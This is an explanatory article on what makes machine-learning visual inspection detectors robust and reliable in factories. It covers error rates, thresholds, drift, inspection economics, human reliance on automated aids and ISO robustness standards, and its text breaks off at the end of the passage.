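# Robustness and Reliability Requirements for Machine-Learning Vision Systems Moving from the Laboratory to Industry

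## What does an industrial inspection detector do, and what changes when it leaves the laboratory?

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software to check manufactured parts for defects such as cracks, scratches, contamination or missing components. It takes over tiring work that people have long done by eye. Older systems rely on hand-written rules, such as where an edge should appear in the image. Newer ones use machine learning, in which software adjusts a model's parameters until its output fits a large set of example images. The model then rates images of new parts.

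Many of these models perform almost perfectly in research tests but never reach production. *Operating Visual Machine Learning Systems in a Manufacturing Environment* (Mascha, 2026), a dissertation that grew out of work at the lamp maker Osram, cites surveys suggesting that most industrial applications never get past a proof of concept. Part of the reason is that a factory uses the model within a detector, the whole chain of camera, lighting, model and threshold used to accept or reject a part, and anything in that chain can change.

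### One part through the station

*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for pharmaceutical strips of five liquid-filled plastic vials. A gripper takes each strip off the conveyor, and a carousel moves it in front of the camera in a set way. Consistent positioning matters because the software later divides every vial into the same four regions, from the flag at the top to the bottom.

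Lighting can determine whether a defect is visible. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) photographed shiny metal parts for Los Alamos National Laboratory. Long gouges on these parts often blend into the reflections around them.

The vial station uses three frames of each strip, which the software cuts into 60 small greyscale patches (three frames, five vials, four regions). The model compresses each patch and then rebuilds it, and the difference between the two versions gives the score:

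φ = 1 − SSIM(X, X̂)

X is the patch and X̂ is the rebuilt patch. SSIM, the structural similarity index, equals 1 when two images are identical, so a perfect copy scores 0. Ferrari and colleagues trained the model only on good vials, so it rebuilds defects badly, and the mismatch raises the score. In one test image, it turned a burn mark into a bubble, which is common in a vial full of liquid.

The detector compares the score with a threshold to reach a decision. Each region has its own threshold, which ranged from roughly 0.016 to 0.047 in the first round of tests, and a single patch above its threshold causes the entire strip to be rejected. The operator's screen then shows a heatmap of where the picture and its copy differ. The detector has to do all this within the 500 milliseconds between acquisitions.

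On many production lines, a person rechecks the parts that the detector rejects. Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, describe how circuit boards rejected by the optical inspection machine go to a manual station, where operators find that many of them are fine. At the plant in *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023), one operator examines every solder pin that the machine has flagged, and a second uses a microscope to examine those that still look bad. The recheck takes labour and covers only rejected parts, so a defective part that the detector accepts moves on to the next process without a person checking it.

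### Two errors and one threshold

A detector can be wrong in two ways. The table shows an invented run of 100,000 parts, of which 100 are defective.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good part (99,900) | 98,901 correct | 999 false rejects |
| Defective part (100) | 5 escapes | 95 correct |

An escape is a defective part that the detector accepts. Statisticians call it a false negative, and Pfab and Rothering call it a slip. A false reject, also known as a false positive, false call or over-reject, is a good part that the detector rejects. The escape rate is the share of defective parts accepted, which in this run is 5 out of 100, or 5%. The false-reject rate is the share of good parts rejected, which is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.

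Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless when defects are this rare. The detector in the table is right 99.0% of the time, but a broken one that accepts everything would be right 99.9% of the time. Carvalho, Durupt and Grandvalet (2023), in *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry*, dismiss accuracy for this reason and recommend looking at the two error rates separately. Separate rates are also useful because the two errors are not equally serious. Mascha and Pfab and Rothering both treat an escape as the more serious one.

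Lowering the threshold catches more defective parts but also rejects more good ones, and raising it does the reverse. As long as some good parts score higher than some defective ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. Choosing a threshold also requires real defective samples, even when training doesn't. Ferrari and colleagues, for example, tuned their thresholds on a calibration set of good and defective samples that they kept separate from the final test set.

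Researchers usually compare models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of defective parts caught against the share of good parts rejected at every possible threshold. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes AUROC more simply as the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that the scores separate the two groups completely.

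A production line runs at one threshold, but AUROC describes a whole family of decision rules, as Carvalho and colleagues point out. In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks*, a study from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel, Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues (2025) set each model's threshold so that 2% of defective parts escaped, then counted the good parts that passed. On images of a real Valeo component, PatchCore had the highest AUROC of the eight models they compared, 0.880, and passed 16.5% of the good parts. MSFlow had a lower AUROC, 0.844, but passed 26.6%. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the worse model for that job, although neither is much use when both reject more than 70% of good parts.

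Sources disagree about whether AUROC misleads when defects are rare. *Mathematics of Data Science* warns that the curve can mislead when one class far outnumbers the other, whereas *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that AUROC means the same thing however rare the positive cases are. Both can be right. AUROC compares one defective part with one good part, so it does not depend on how common defects are. It therefore cannot show how many of the rejected parts are good, a proportion that changes with the defect rate.

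### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

Two kinds of model can supply the score. One is a classifier, which learns to distinguish good parts from defective ones by training on labelled images of both. Images of defective parts are hard to get; most of the published methods that Baitieva and colleagues reviewed train on only ten.

An anomaly detector trains mainly or only on images of good parts and scores how far a new image departs from them. The vial model computes this score by rebuilding the image, while PatchCore compares the image with stored numerical descriptions of small areas of good images. Researchers often call such models unsupervised, but Baitieva and colleagues consider that term misleading because the training images must all show good parts, and they prefer "one-class".

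Anomaly detectors are attractive because nobody has to list the defects in advance. Carvalho and colleagues consider the ability to catch defects absent from the training data a basic requirement of industrial inspection. Deviation from normal is easiest to measure when the image contains something foreign, such as a crack or a stain. A missing or wrongly assembled component is harder to detect because the model has to recognize that something normal is absent. Baitieva and colleagues argue that this requires the model to take the general context of the image into account.

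### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

Standards bodies distinguish between accuracy, robustness and reliability, though everyday speech uses the words almost interchangeably. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency is now revising, takes its definitions from the international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values. Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Reliability is its ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given period and under given conditions.

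A detector's accuracy is how well it sorts a particular batch of parts. Its robustness is whether it sorts them equally well when a lamp has dimmed or a part sits slightly askew. Whoever writes a robustness requirement has to specify how dim and how askew. Its reliability is whether it keeps sorting well after months of running every shift. A detector can be accurate on its test images without being robust or reliable. It can also be robust to every change its makers considered and still fail in service because of one they missed. NIST notes that improving accuracy can reduce robustness, and vice versa.

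### Why a model only works on data like its training data

Training picks the parameters that give the smallest average error L over a set of training images. The hope is that the error will stay about as small on new images, and Mascha spells out the condition attached to this. If the training set S_T and a new set S′ are both samples from the same distribution, meaning the same underlying mix of parts and imaging conditions, then

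L(S_T) ≈ L(S′)

Developers check this by holding back some of their images and testing on those. The check is valid for images from the same collection, which normally satisfy the condition automatically, but it doesn't guarantee anything about images from elsewhere.

When such images fall between known examples, a model interpolates, usually well. When they fall outside those examples, it extrapolates, which Mascha describes as basically guessing. For example, a polynomial fitted to part of a sine wave follows the wave within that part but diverges from it outside, where a person would continue the pattern. Mascha also trained a neural network to separate points on two spirals and then tested it on points further along the spirals. The network misclassified points there with high output values, and its outputs were uncertain only at the border between the two groups. A high confidence score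 is therefore no evidence that an image resembles anything in the training set.

The direction of the error matters in inspection. Mascha argues that a classifier tends to label unfamiliar images "good" because its training data contains so few images of defects. Defective parts then pass inspection, which are called escapes. An anomaly detector should tend to make the opposite error, because its design allows a change in lighting to raise its score just as a scratch does. The likely result is a run of false rejects.

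Distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images a detector receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that builds up over time on a running line. Mascha treats each image as the product of the part, the camera's settings, and outside influences such as a dirty lens, particles in the air or stray light, so a change in any of these changes the image. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) lists typical causes of drift, such as temperature, humidity, worn tools and new batches of material, and notes that they act gradually, unlike the abrupt switches that existing datasets simulate.

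### From laboratory to plant

Time is the most obvious difference. According to Mascha, training data are usually collected over a few weeks, while the application is expected to run for several years. Collecting more images does not by itself close that gap. Ferrari and colleagues trained on 2,815,200 patches, but all of them came from 782 physical strips photographed repeatedly. Public research data have the same weakness. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for inspection under changing production conditions, notes that the datasets it draws on only partly reflect how real lines vary over time, in operation and between sensors.

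Laboratory defects also differ from those in production. Real defects are scarce and companies guard them, so researchers often buy good objects and damage them by hand. Baitieva and colleagues count four or five defect types in most recent datasets, but more than 20 in some real production data. Even a factory's own list of defects is never complete. In *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions*, Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues (2025) warn that new kinds of anomaly appear during operation and that a model trained once on a fixed dataset may miss them. There is therefore no good answer to how much data is enough.

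Defects are also far rarer on a production line than in a test set. Mascha gives a rate often below one in a thousand, so collecting 100 real defects can mean inspecting more than 100,000 parts. In the Los Alamos images, almost 9% of the parts are rejects, and the kit that Ferrari and colleagues used for their final test held more defective products (141) than good ones (120). Test sets do need enough defects to measure performance.

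Industrial parts also vary much less than the subjects of everyday photographs, because a good production process aims to make them nearly identical. The overall image therefore carries little information, and the verdict depends on small details. *Supervised Anomaly Detection for Complex Industrial Images* (2024) describes a Valeo component on which small scratches on the round piezoelectric element are allowed, but any pollution makes the part defective. A model has to distinguish these two kinds of faint mark using a rule that people set and can change.

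Cameras in a laboratory tend to work under good conditions. *ISP-AD* (2025), a dataset of screen-printed parts from a factory floor, reports that most public datasets lean towards optimal imaging, which makes methods look more applicable than they are. Researchers can also exclude awkward material, which a detector on a live line cannot do. Szklarzewski and colleagues left out one of their ten trays because its colours and zoom did not match the others. Plants often add cameras to machines that were not designed for them. In Mascha's halogen-lamp weld inspection, the camera had to look through a pinhole in the socket. Ferrari and colleagues carefully rebuilt their production imaging setup in the laboratory, but the replica did not reproduce one condition of the real machine, where the liquid in the vials was already moving when the strip arrived. They judged the effect harmless from experience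 with earlier machines.

The production line also determines how fast the detector must work. Half a second per strip is a tight limit, and Alzarooni and colleagues report that in circuit-board production a component can pass under the camera and be assembled in less than 10 seconds. These time limits restrict which models are practical. Baitieva and colleagues left out recent diffusion models because they were too slow and computationally demanding. Speed also limits how many images the detector can use. The vial model was trained on 16 frames per pass, but the test setup for the working machine keeps only three of them to reduce the load on its computer.

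The people who work with the detector are usually not specialists in machine learning. Mascha distinguishes the operator who keeps the machine running, the process engineer who oversees several production steps, and the domain expert who can say what counts as a defect. Szklarzewski and colleagues found that many existing tools were command-line programs or closed boxes, while the inspectors they worked with viewed images one by one and logged their decisions in a spreadsheet. Their replacement shows the inspector the heatmap and the suspected defect. The inspector can accept the defect, reject it or redraw its outline, and still makes the final decision on the part.

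## Why does an unreliable detector lose its value?

A detector is useful because it reduces human inspection work and keeps defective parts from reaching customers. Error rates that look harmless as percentages can eliminate both benefits, because good parts vastly outnumber defective ones on most lines.

### Rare defects and full reject bins

If the 100,000 parts in the earlier example, 100 of them defective, are one day's production, and the escape and false-reject rates are now both 2%, the detector catches 98 of the defective parts. It also rejects 2% of the 99,900 good ones, which is 1,998 parts. The reject bin then holds 2,096 parts, fewer than 5% of them defective.

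The general rule is

share of rejects that are defective = d(1 − e) / [d(1 − e) + f(1 − d)]

where d is the defect rate, e the escape rate and f the false-reject rate. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, or precision. When defects are rare, it depends mostly on how f compares with d. Here f is twenty times d, so there are about twenty false rejects for every real one.

The table keeps the escape rate at 2% and changes only the false-reject rate. It assumes a person needs 20 seconds to re-check each rejected part.

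| False-reject rate | Good parts rejected per day | Defective parts rejected per day | Share of rejects that are defective | Re-checking per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 98 | about 50% | 1.1 hours |
| 2% | 1,998 | 98 | 4.7% | 11.6 hours |
| 10% | 9,990 | 98 | 1.0% | 56 hours |

If drift raises the false-reject rate from 2% to 10%, the number of people the plant needs on eight-hour shifts rises from one and a half to seven, even though the detector catches no more defects. For about half the rejected parts to be defective, engineers have to lower the false-reject rate to 0.1%, the same as the defect rate.

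As production improves, a smaller share of the rejected products are defective. If the plant halves its defect rate and leaves the detector unchanged, that share falls from 4.7% to 2.4%. Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026), in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, point out that quality should be highest at the end of the line, because earlier checks have already removed many defective products. Manufacturers often want a final inspection there.

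### What a detector is worth per part

A simple formula puts these costs together. Per part inspected, the value of a detector that replaces manual inspection is

V = M − rR − d(e − e₀)C − S

- M is the cost of the manual inspection that the detector saves.
- r is the share of all parts that it rejects, and R is the cost of one re-check.
- d is the defect rate, e is the escape rate of the new station, and e₀ is the escape rate of the inspectors it replaces.
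- C is the cost of one escape.
- S is the cost of the system, spread over all the parts it will inspect.

If an inspector needs 5 seconds per part and costs €30 an hour, inspecting 100,000 parts a day by hand takes 139 hours and costs about €4,170. Re-checking a rejected part takes as long as four ordinary inspections. With 2% false rejects, re-checking costs about €350 a day, so the detector still saves most of the labour cost. With 10%, re-checking costs about €1,680, which reduces the saving to roughly €2,490 before counting the other two terms. On labour alone, the detector breaks even when it rejects a quarter of all parts.

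Escapes can use up the saving faster. Of the day's 100,000 parts, 100 are defective. If the detector misses eight more of these than the inspectors did, and each escape costs €500 in returns and replacement, the loss is €4,000 a day, nearly the entire wage bill for manual inspection.

*Application of machine vision and AI in general assembly manufacturing*, a master's thesis by M. Hannula (2026), estimates the costs of several systems planned for the car maker Valmet Automotive. One is a tunnel of 30 cameras that looks for scratches and dents in the paint. It would cost €150,380 to set up and €1,420 a year to run. Its whole estimated benefit, €100,000 a year, is the pay of two inspectors the plant would no longer need. Hannula calculates a net gain of about €180,000 over five years, with future money discounted at 15% a year.

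By the same calculation, the gain is only about €12,000 if one of the two inspectors has to stay, and there is a loss of about €155,000 if both do. Hannula advises planners to count the manual inspection that system errors cause, but the running costs listed for the tunnel cover only electricity and maintenance.

A smaller system in the thesis would check that rubber plugs are in place under the car. It would cost €10,610 and save €6,500 a year, of which €5,000 comes from sparing inspectors 20 seconds on each of 30,000 cars and the rest from avoided rework. If the inspectors keep checking the plugs themselves, only the rework saving remains, and the payback time grows from 20 months to more than seven years, which is longer than the five-year production contract assumed in the calculation. Staff from two departments told Hannula that management approves such projects only if they pay back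 quickly.

### Frequent errors and unpredictable ones

A plant can plan for a detector that makes the same number of errors every day. On the line above, a detector that rejects 4% of good parts daily creates about 23 hours of re-checking a day. A second detector rejects 2% on four days of a five-day week and 10% on the other, and nobody knows in advance which day that will be. It makes fewer false rejects over the week, but a plant that keeps 23 hours of re-checking available each day has idle staff on four days and is 33 hours short when the rate reaches 10%.

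Unpredictable escapes are worse. A person who re-checks a wrongly rejected part can see within seconds that it is good, but nobody checks the accepted parts. When the escape rate climbs, the first sign may be a customer complaint weeks later, and by then the plant doesn't know which days' output to distrust. If an escape could have serious consequences, the safe response is to inspect every part again, as people had to do at one weld station.

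At that point M falls to zero, because inspectors are again doing the 139 hours of manual work. The plant still pays for the system and can gain only if it catches defects that the inspectors would have missed. A detector that steadily rejects 10% of good parts, with a known and acceptable escape rate, still saves 83 of those 139 hours, whereas one that rejects only 2% saves none if nobody can confirm its escape rate.

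C determines how far this argument applies. Wheat and colleagues contrast a missed paint bubble, which may annoy a customer, with missed contamination of food by dangerous bacteria, which may put a customer in hospital. A maker of cheap parts with mainly cosmetic defects can tolerate a varying escape rate.

### How people respond to an unreliable aid

The calculation so far assumes that the person at the re-check station releases every good part and stops every bad one. Experiments on people working with automated aids give little support for that assumption. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who call over-reliance on automation *misuse* and neglect of it *disuse*. They trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition is when they set the threshold, as with the reject bin above. They use a third term,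 *abuse*, for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who must work around the automation, which can lead to both misuse and disuse.

The experiment closest to factory inspection took place at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, analysed the decisions of 48 factory workers who each judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw a model's quality score for each image, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to also see a heatmap of the suspicious areas.

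| | Defective boards caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Workers with the score only | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards accepted and the share of defective boards rejected. Workers who saw only the score did worse than the model would have done alone, letting through 18% of the defective boards against the model's 7%. The main reason was disuse, as they were 3.6 times as likely as the heatmap group to overrule the model when it was right. They also corrected fewer of its mistakes, 86.4% against the heatmap group's 96.9%. Workers took about 5 seconds a board with or without the heatmap.

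Two features of the experiment's design limit what a plant can learn from it. It had no group working without a model, so it doesn't show whether the bare score was better or worse than no aid. And 14% of the boards were defective, so the workers saw real defects far more often than they would at a re-check station where only 5% of the rejects are defective.

When a re-checker wrongly overrules a correct rejection, a caught defect becomes an escape. In the example of 100,000 parts, the detector alone misses 2 of the 100 defective parts. If re-checkers wrongly release 10% of the 98 it caught, about 12 defective parts escape in total. The escape rate e in the value formula therefore has to include both the detector's misses and the re-checkers' wrong releases.

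Over-trust appeared in the second half of the same study. Senoner and colleagues gave 113 radiologists 50 chest X-rays and a model that found only 71.4% of the images with lung lesions. The heatmap again improved balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but it did not help the radiologists catch the model's errors. Radiologists with the heatmap overruled 50.8% of the model's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without it. A heatmap may help most where the expert can check the highlighted spot against a clear standard, such as whether a component is missing, but the study did not test that explanation.

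Under-reliance seems to be more common than over-reliance overall. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found it more often, though with large differences between settings. The study's own participants missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled on 1.7%. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* gave participants a much better aid than many factories have. Its sensitivity was d′ = 3, meaning that its average scores for the two kinds of case lay three standard deviations apart, enough to be right about 93% of the time with a neutral threshold. Participants working with the aid still used the information about as inefficiently as the worst of the models used for comparison, and less efficiently than pairs of people.

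Trust built up or lost on earlier cases carries over to later ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared the trust users reported in an AI assistant after each interaction with what those users did next. Lower trust went with more under-reliance, and the correlations ranged from −0.74 to −0.90 across the tasks. The experiment didn't involve inspection, but it suggests that a week of bad lighting on a production line could keep costing money after someone has fixed the lamp, because operators could still distrust the detector.

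### How bad must an aid be to do harm?

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies containing 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. For each comparison, they scored performance with the aid as significantly better, significantly worse or no different. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's "reliability", which in this literature means accuracy. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below that point, an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

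Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts was accurate enough to show on their main screens. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and replaced the coarse scores with effect sizes, meaning the difference in performance divided by its standard deviation. Their line was

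effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which crosses zero at 65%. The confidence interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from the aid, and both came from the same research group using similar tasks. Without those two, Rein and colleagues could not have found a crossing point within the data at all. The figure of 70% is a rough average over flying, driving and laboratory search tasks, and nobody should write it into a specification for a factory.

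Like any accuracy figure, this measure of reliability is also a poor guide when defects are rare. The detector with a 2% rate for each type of error scores 98%, yet 19 of every 20 rejects are false. The conflict-warning tool had the same problem. Its reliability was above the upper end of Rein and colleagues' interval when they gave it credit for staying silent about many aircraft that were in no danger, and below the lower end when they gave no credit for silence. They concluded that a correct silence should count only as far as it gives the controller useful information.

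The kind of error may matter as well as the number. In one experiment in Rein and colleagues' collection, students did a flight task with one of two aids, each right 60% of the time. One aid caught every event but raised a false alarm in 80% of the uneventful cases, while the other never raised a false alarm but caught only 20% of events. The aid prone to false alarms clearly hurt performance, with effect sizes of −2.2 and −2.4. The effect sizes for the aid prone to misses were −1.0 and +0.4, neither statistically significant. In the other study that found harm, however, the two kinds of aid did about equal damage.

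*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) points out that most of the studies in which false alarms did more harm than misses used difficult detection tasks. When people can easily see for themselves that the aid is wrong, the two errors seem to lower trust by similar amounts. An operator who picks up a rejected part and sees nothing wrong with it can easily recognize a false reject, but usually can't recognize an escape because the accepted part has gone.

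An aid can help even when many of its alarms are false. In a baggage-screening experiment that Rein and colleagues included, an aid improved the volunteers' performance even though fewer than half of its alarms were real. However, the volunteers had no other task and could see every image, whereas a re-checker on a production line may also be loading machines and sees only the rejects. The share of real alarms in the experiment was also about ten times as high as in the 2% example.

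*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people depend on an aid less as it gets worse, but may keep depending on it when it is correct less than about 75% of the time, even though they would then do better to ignore it. A plant therefore can't rely on its operators to notice that a detector has drifted and switch back to their own judgment in time.

### A steel mill where missed warnings cost little

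Errors do the least damage when the detector adds to existing work without replacing any of it. Kurrey, Pujari and Gupta (2025), in *Process Integrated Computer Vision for Real-Time Failure Prediction in Steel Rolling Mill*, report six months of use at a mill that rolls hot steel billets into reinforcing bars. The mill's worst interruptions are cobbles, in which the hot bar leaves its path and jams the line. The system uses cameras to detect warning signs, such as a vibrating rod or a diverter that has shifted out of position. It then alerts the operators, but it doesn't accept or reject any product.

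The mill used to have about 60 cobbles a month, each of which stopped production for around 30 minutes. The system helped prevent nearly ten a month, which saved about five hours of production. At 2.1 million rupees an hour, five hours are worth 10.5 million rupees. Kurrey and colleagues give 11.5 million, slightly more than their own inputs produce. They don't report what the system cost, so the net gain is unknown.

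The models caught more than 90% of the vibration and misalignment events in the labelled data, but about five in six cobbles still happened. Some probably have causes that the cameras can't see, or develop too quickly for anyone to act. An inspection station that stopped only one problem in six would be a failure. This system is still worth having because a cobble without a warning leaves the mill no worse off than it was without the system. In the formula, M is zero and the gain comes entirely from a lower rate of missed problems.

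Sixty false alarms in a month would have cancelled the five hours saved if operators had stopped the mill for five minutes each time. Two features of the design limit unnecessary stops. Operators can look at the live video, with the suspected problem marked, before they act. The system also reads signals from the mill's own controls and pauses detection when no steel is on the line or when staff are testing equipment by hand. Kurrey and colleagues credit this combination for a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, though they do not say what that is a percentage of.

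### When a mediocre detector still pays

The main exception to this argument is a detector used as a first screen before a better check. It can make many errors of one kind and keep its value, provided the second check catches them. Wheat and colleagues explain that the kind of error it can make depends on where the second check is placed.

If the second check covers the rejected parts, the accepted ones are not inspected again. The escape rate then has to stay low, while a false reject only adds the time of a re-check. This arrangement saves inspection labour. If the second check covers the accepted parts and the rejected ones go straight to scrap, the false-reject rate has to stay low instead, because every false reject destroys a good part, while the second check can catch escapes. This saves very little inspection, since nearly all parts still go through the second check. It makes sense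 mainly when removing a bad part early avoids expensive processing later.

In the labour-saving arrangement, even a mediocre screen can be useful if re-checks are quick enough. If re-checking a part takes as long as the original manual inspection (R = M), the value formula gives a labour saving of (1 − r)M, where r is the share of parts rejected. A screen that rejects 70% of all parts then saves inspectors 30% of their work, and the MSFlow model, which passed 26.6% of the good Valeo parts, could save about a quarter. If a re-check takes four times as long as the original inspection, however, a screen saves labour only when it rejects fewer than 25% of parts, so the MSFlow model would add work.

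The second check can be another image instead of a person. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station that Bosch uses in series production to inspect fuel injector needles. A servo turns each needle through 18 positions, and two cameras photograph it at each one. On individual images, the model that looks for small defects near the tip finds only 37% of the marked defects, and nearly half of what it flags is wrong. But it has 18 chances to find a defect on each needle, and a defect hidden by a reflection at one angle may be visible at the next.

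In a test on 380 needles, the station rejected a needle whenever either of its two models flagged any image. It caught all 104 defective needles but also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones, or 57.6%. The engineers then added ten fixed rules from the plant's existing quality standards to determine whether a flagged mark matters. For example, the station now ignores marks below a minimum size and accepts grinding marks up to a certain size in less critical areas, but it rejects a needle if one image shows more than five small permitted marks. With the same models and thresholds, the station then rejected 30 good needles, or 10.9%, and still caught all 104 defective ones.

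Much of the apparent model error therefore came from the difference between detecting a mark and deciding that the mark makes the part unacceptable. Rules can make that decision with little effort if the acceptance standard is already precise, but they can't recover a defect that the first stage never flagged. Catching 104 out of 104 defects is also compatible with a true escape rate of almost 3%. More than a quarter of the test needles were defective, whereas on a line with one defective part per thousand, a false-reject rate of 10.9% would mean that fewer than 1% of rejected parts were actually defective.

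A screen of this kind saves money when the second check, the extra defects that escape and the system itself together cost less than inspecting everything by hand. The second check also has to be better than the first and reasonably independent of it. A tired operator who has released 95 of the last 100 rejects may release the next one too. Wheat and colleagues list this loss of trust, known as alarm fatigue, among the drawbacks of a high false-positive rate. Some plants limit the second check further by passing only doubtful images to a person.

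Even if the arrangement tolerates false rejects, nobody re-checks the parts the screen accepts, so the screen's escape rate has to stay low on every shift and with every new batch. Krishnaraj and Chopade say that maintaining their result depends on stable optical conditions and on adapting the inspection when new kinds of defect appear.

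## What does robustness mean for a deployed vision system?

Most detectors, like the Bosch station, work well only under certain conditions. A plant that orders a "robust" detector without saying how much conditions will vary can't test whether it has received one. To make this testable, the plant has to specify which changes the detector must withstand, how large each can be, and the highest error rates allowed under those changes. It also has to decide what the station does when conditions go beyond those limits.

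### From "any circumstances" to an operating range

*Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), the overview that opens the joint ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". No detector can meet this definition, since none works without light. NIST's definition only requires this under a "variety of circumstances", which is easier to meet but doesn't specify which circumstances count.

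The second part of the series, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), closes most of this gap with the idea of a domain, the set of possible inputs to a network. Engineers describe a domain by attributes with clear bounds. In one example, a face detector's domain covers faces at least 40 pixels wide and high. The equivalent for an inspection station is its operating range, the stated conditions of light, position, part variants and speed in which the detector must meet its limits. Robustness means meeting them throughout that range.

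The same document distinguishes stability, how much a network's output stays the same when its input changes, from sensitivity, how much the output varies. A detector needs both, because its output should stay the same when the lamp dims and change when a scratch appears. The two can conflict, since training a model to ignore small changes in brightness may also make it miss faint stains.

A draft third part, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), covers statistical testing. It requires an organisation to set its pass marks before the test and justify them. In one method, testers measure performance in expected and unexpected conditions and call the system robust if the drop is small enough. That rule ignores the starting level. A detector that misses 30% of defects in both good and poor light shows no drop, so a plant also needs absolute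 limits.

A separate standard, 25059, lists the qualities of AI systems and places robustness under reliability. In ISO's *Software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2022), a draft of the first edition, a robust system maintains its "level of performance". CEN's *Software engineering*, the draft second edition, which the European standards body plans to adopt, replaces this with "functional correctness", meaning correct results with the precision needed. The new wording is clearer because "performance" can also mean speed. Under it, a vial detector that sorted perfectly but took 700 milliseconds instead of 500 would count as robust, so cycle time needs its own limit.

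The table gives the editions that ISO listed in mid-2026. Both drafts can still change.

| Document | Latest edition | What a robust system maintains |
|---|---|---|
| 24029-1, overview | First edition, March 2021 | Level of performance, under any circumstances |
| 24029-2, formal methods | First edition, August 2023 | Level of performance, under varying conditions |
| 24029-3, statistical methods | Draft, December 2025 | Level of performance, under any circumstances |
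| 25059, quality models | First edition, June 2023; draft second edition, vote closed March 2026 | Functional correctness, under any circumstances (draft wording) |

### A sample requirement

The following requirement is an illustration, and its figures are invented:

> Whenever the light on the part is between 70% and 130% of its nominal level and the part lies within 2 mm of its nominal position, the detector shall accept at most 1% of defective parts and reject at most 0.5% of good parts, using one fixed threshold. When the light or the position is outside this range, the station shall signal this to the operator.

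On the example line with 100,000 parts a day, 100 of them defective, these limits allow one escape and about 500 false rejects a day. The detector would reject about 600 parts a day, including the 99 defective parts it catches, and re-checking them at 20 seconds each would take a little over three hours.

The fixed threshold matters because a change in light can shift all of an anomaly detector's scores. If dim light raises the scores of good and defective parts equally, their order stays the same and so does AUROC, but many good parts score above the threshold. A tester who chose a new threshold for each light level would hide this problem, and a production line can't adjust its threshold this way unless someone has designed it to.

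The two conditions apply together, so the detector has to cope with a part that lies 2 mm out of position in 70% light. ISO's draft third part calls for tests of each change alone, where possible, and of meaningful combinations. Testing each change alone shows which one causes the errors, and testing combinations shows whether changes that are tolerable separately cause too many errors together.

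The requirement refers to light on the part instead of brightness in the image because multiplying every pixel by 0.7 in software doesn't reproduce the effect of a dimmer lamp. Overexposed highlights stay featureless in the software version, but a dimmer lamp may bring back their detail. The camera's noise also changes differently. Photographing the same parts under both light levels avoids the problem. The ISO draft calls such images minimal pairs because they differ only in the condition under test.

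A real version would also have to define "defective", including how the plant treats borderline marks. Otherwise, the supplier can count a verdict as a correct rejection while the buyer counts the same verdict as a false reject.

### Finding the changes that matter

*Making machine vision robust* (Williamson, 2017) lists the influences that a supplier of vision equipment expects in a factory, including variation between parts, handling, vibration, ambient light, temperature, dust, water, oil and electromagnetic radiation. One cause can alter the image in several ways. As a station warms up, its LEDs grow dimmer, the camera sensor produces more noise and metal parts expand. A plant that writes "temperature" in its requirement therefore has to work out the resulting changes in light, noise and size. Williamson recommends a German guideline, VDI/VDE/VDMA 2632-2, which guides the buyer through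 the parts, their contamination and positioning, and the surrounding disturbances. The guideline also standardizes the vocabulary, so a buyer can compare suppliers' offers directly.

A checklist reduces the chance of missing something. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used CV-HAZOP, which has 1,470 entries describing hazards in computer vision. To find the right entry, an engineer asks three things:

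- Where in the vision process does the change occur? The options are the light source, the medium the light crosses, the object, the observer (here the camera) and the algorithm.
- Which property does it affect there?
- How does it alter that property? A guide word such as "less" describes this.

Blur from a badly focused lens, for example, is entry 1018, which concerns the focus of the observer.

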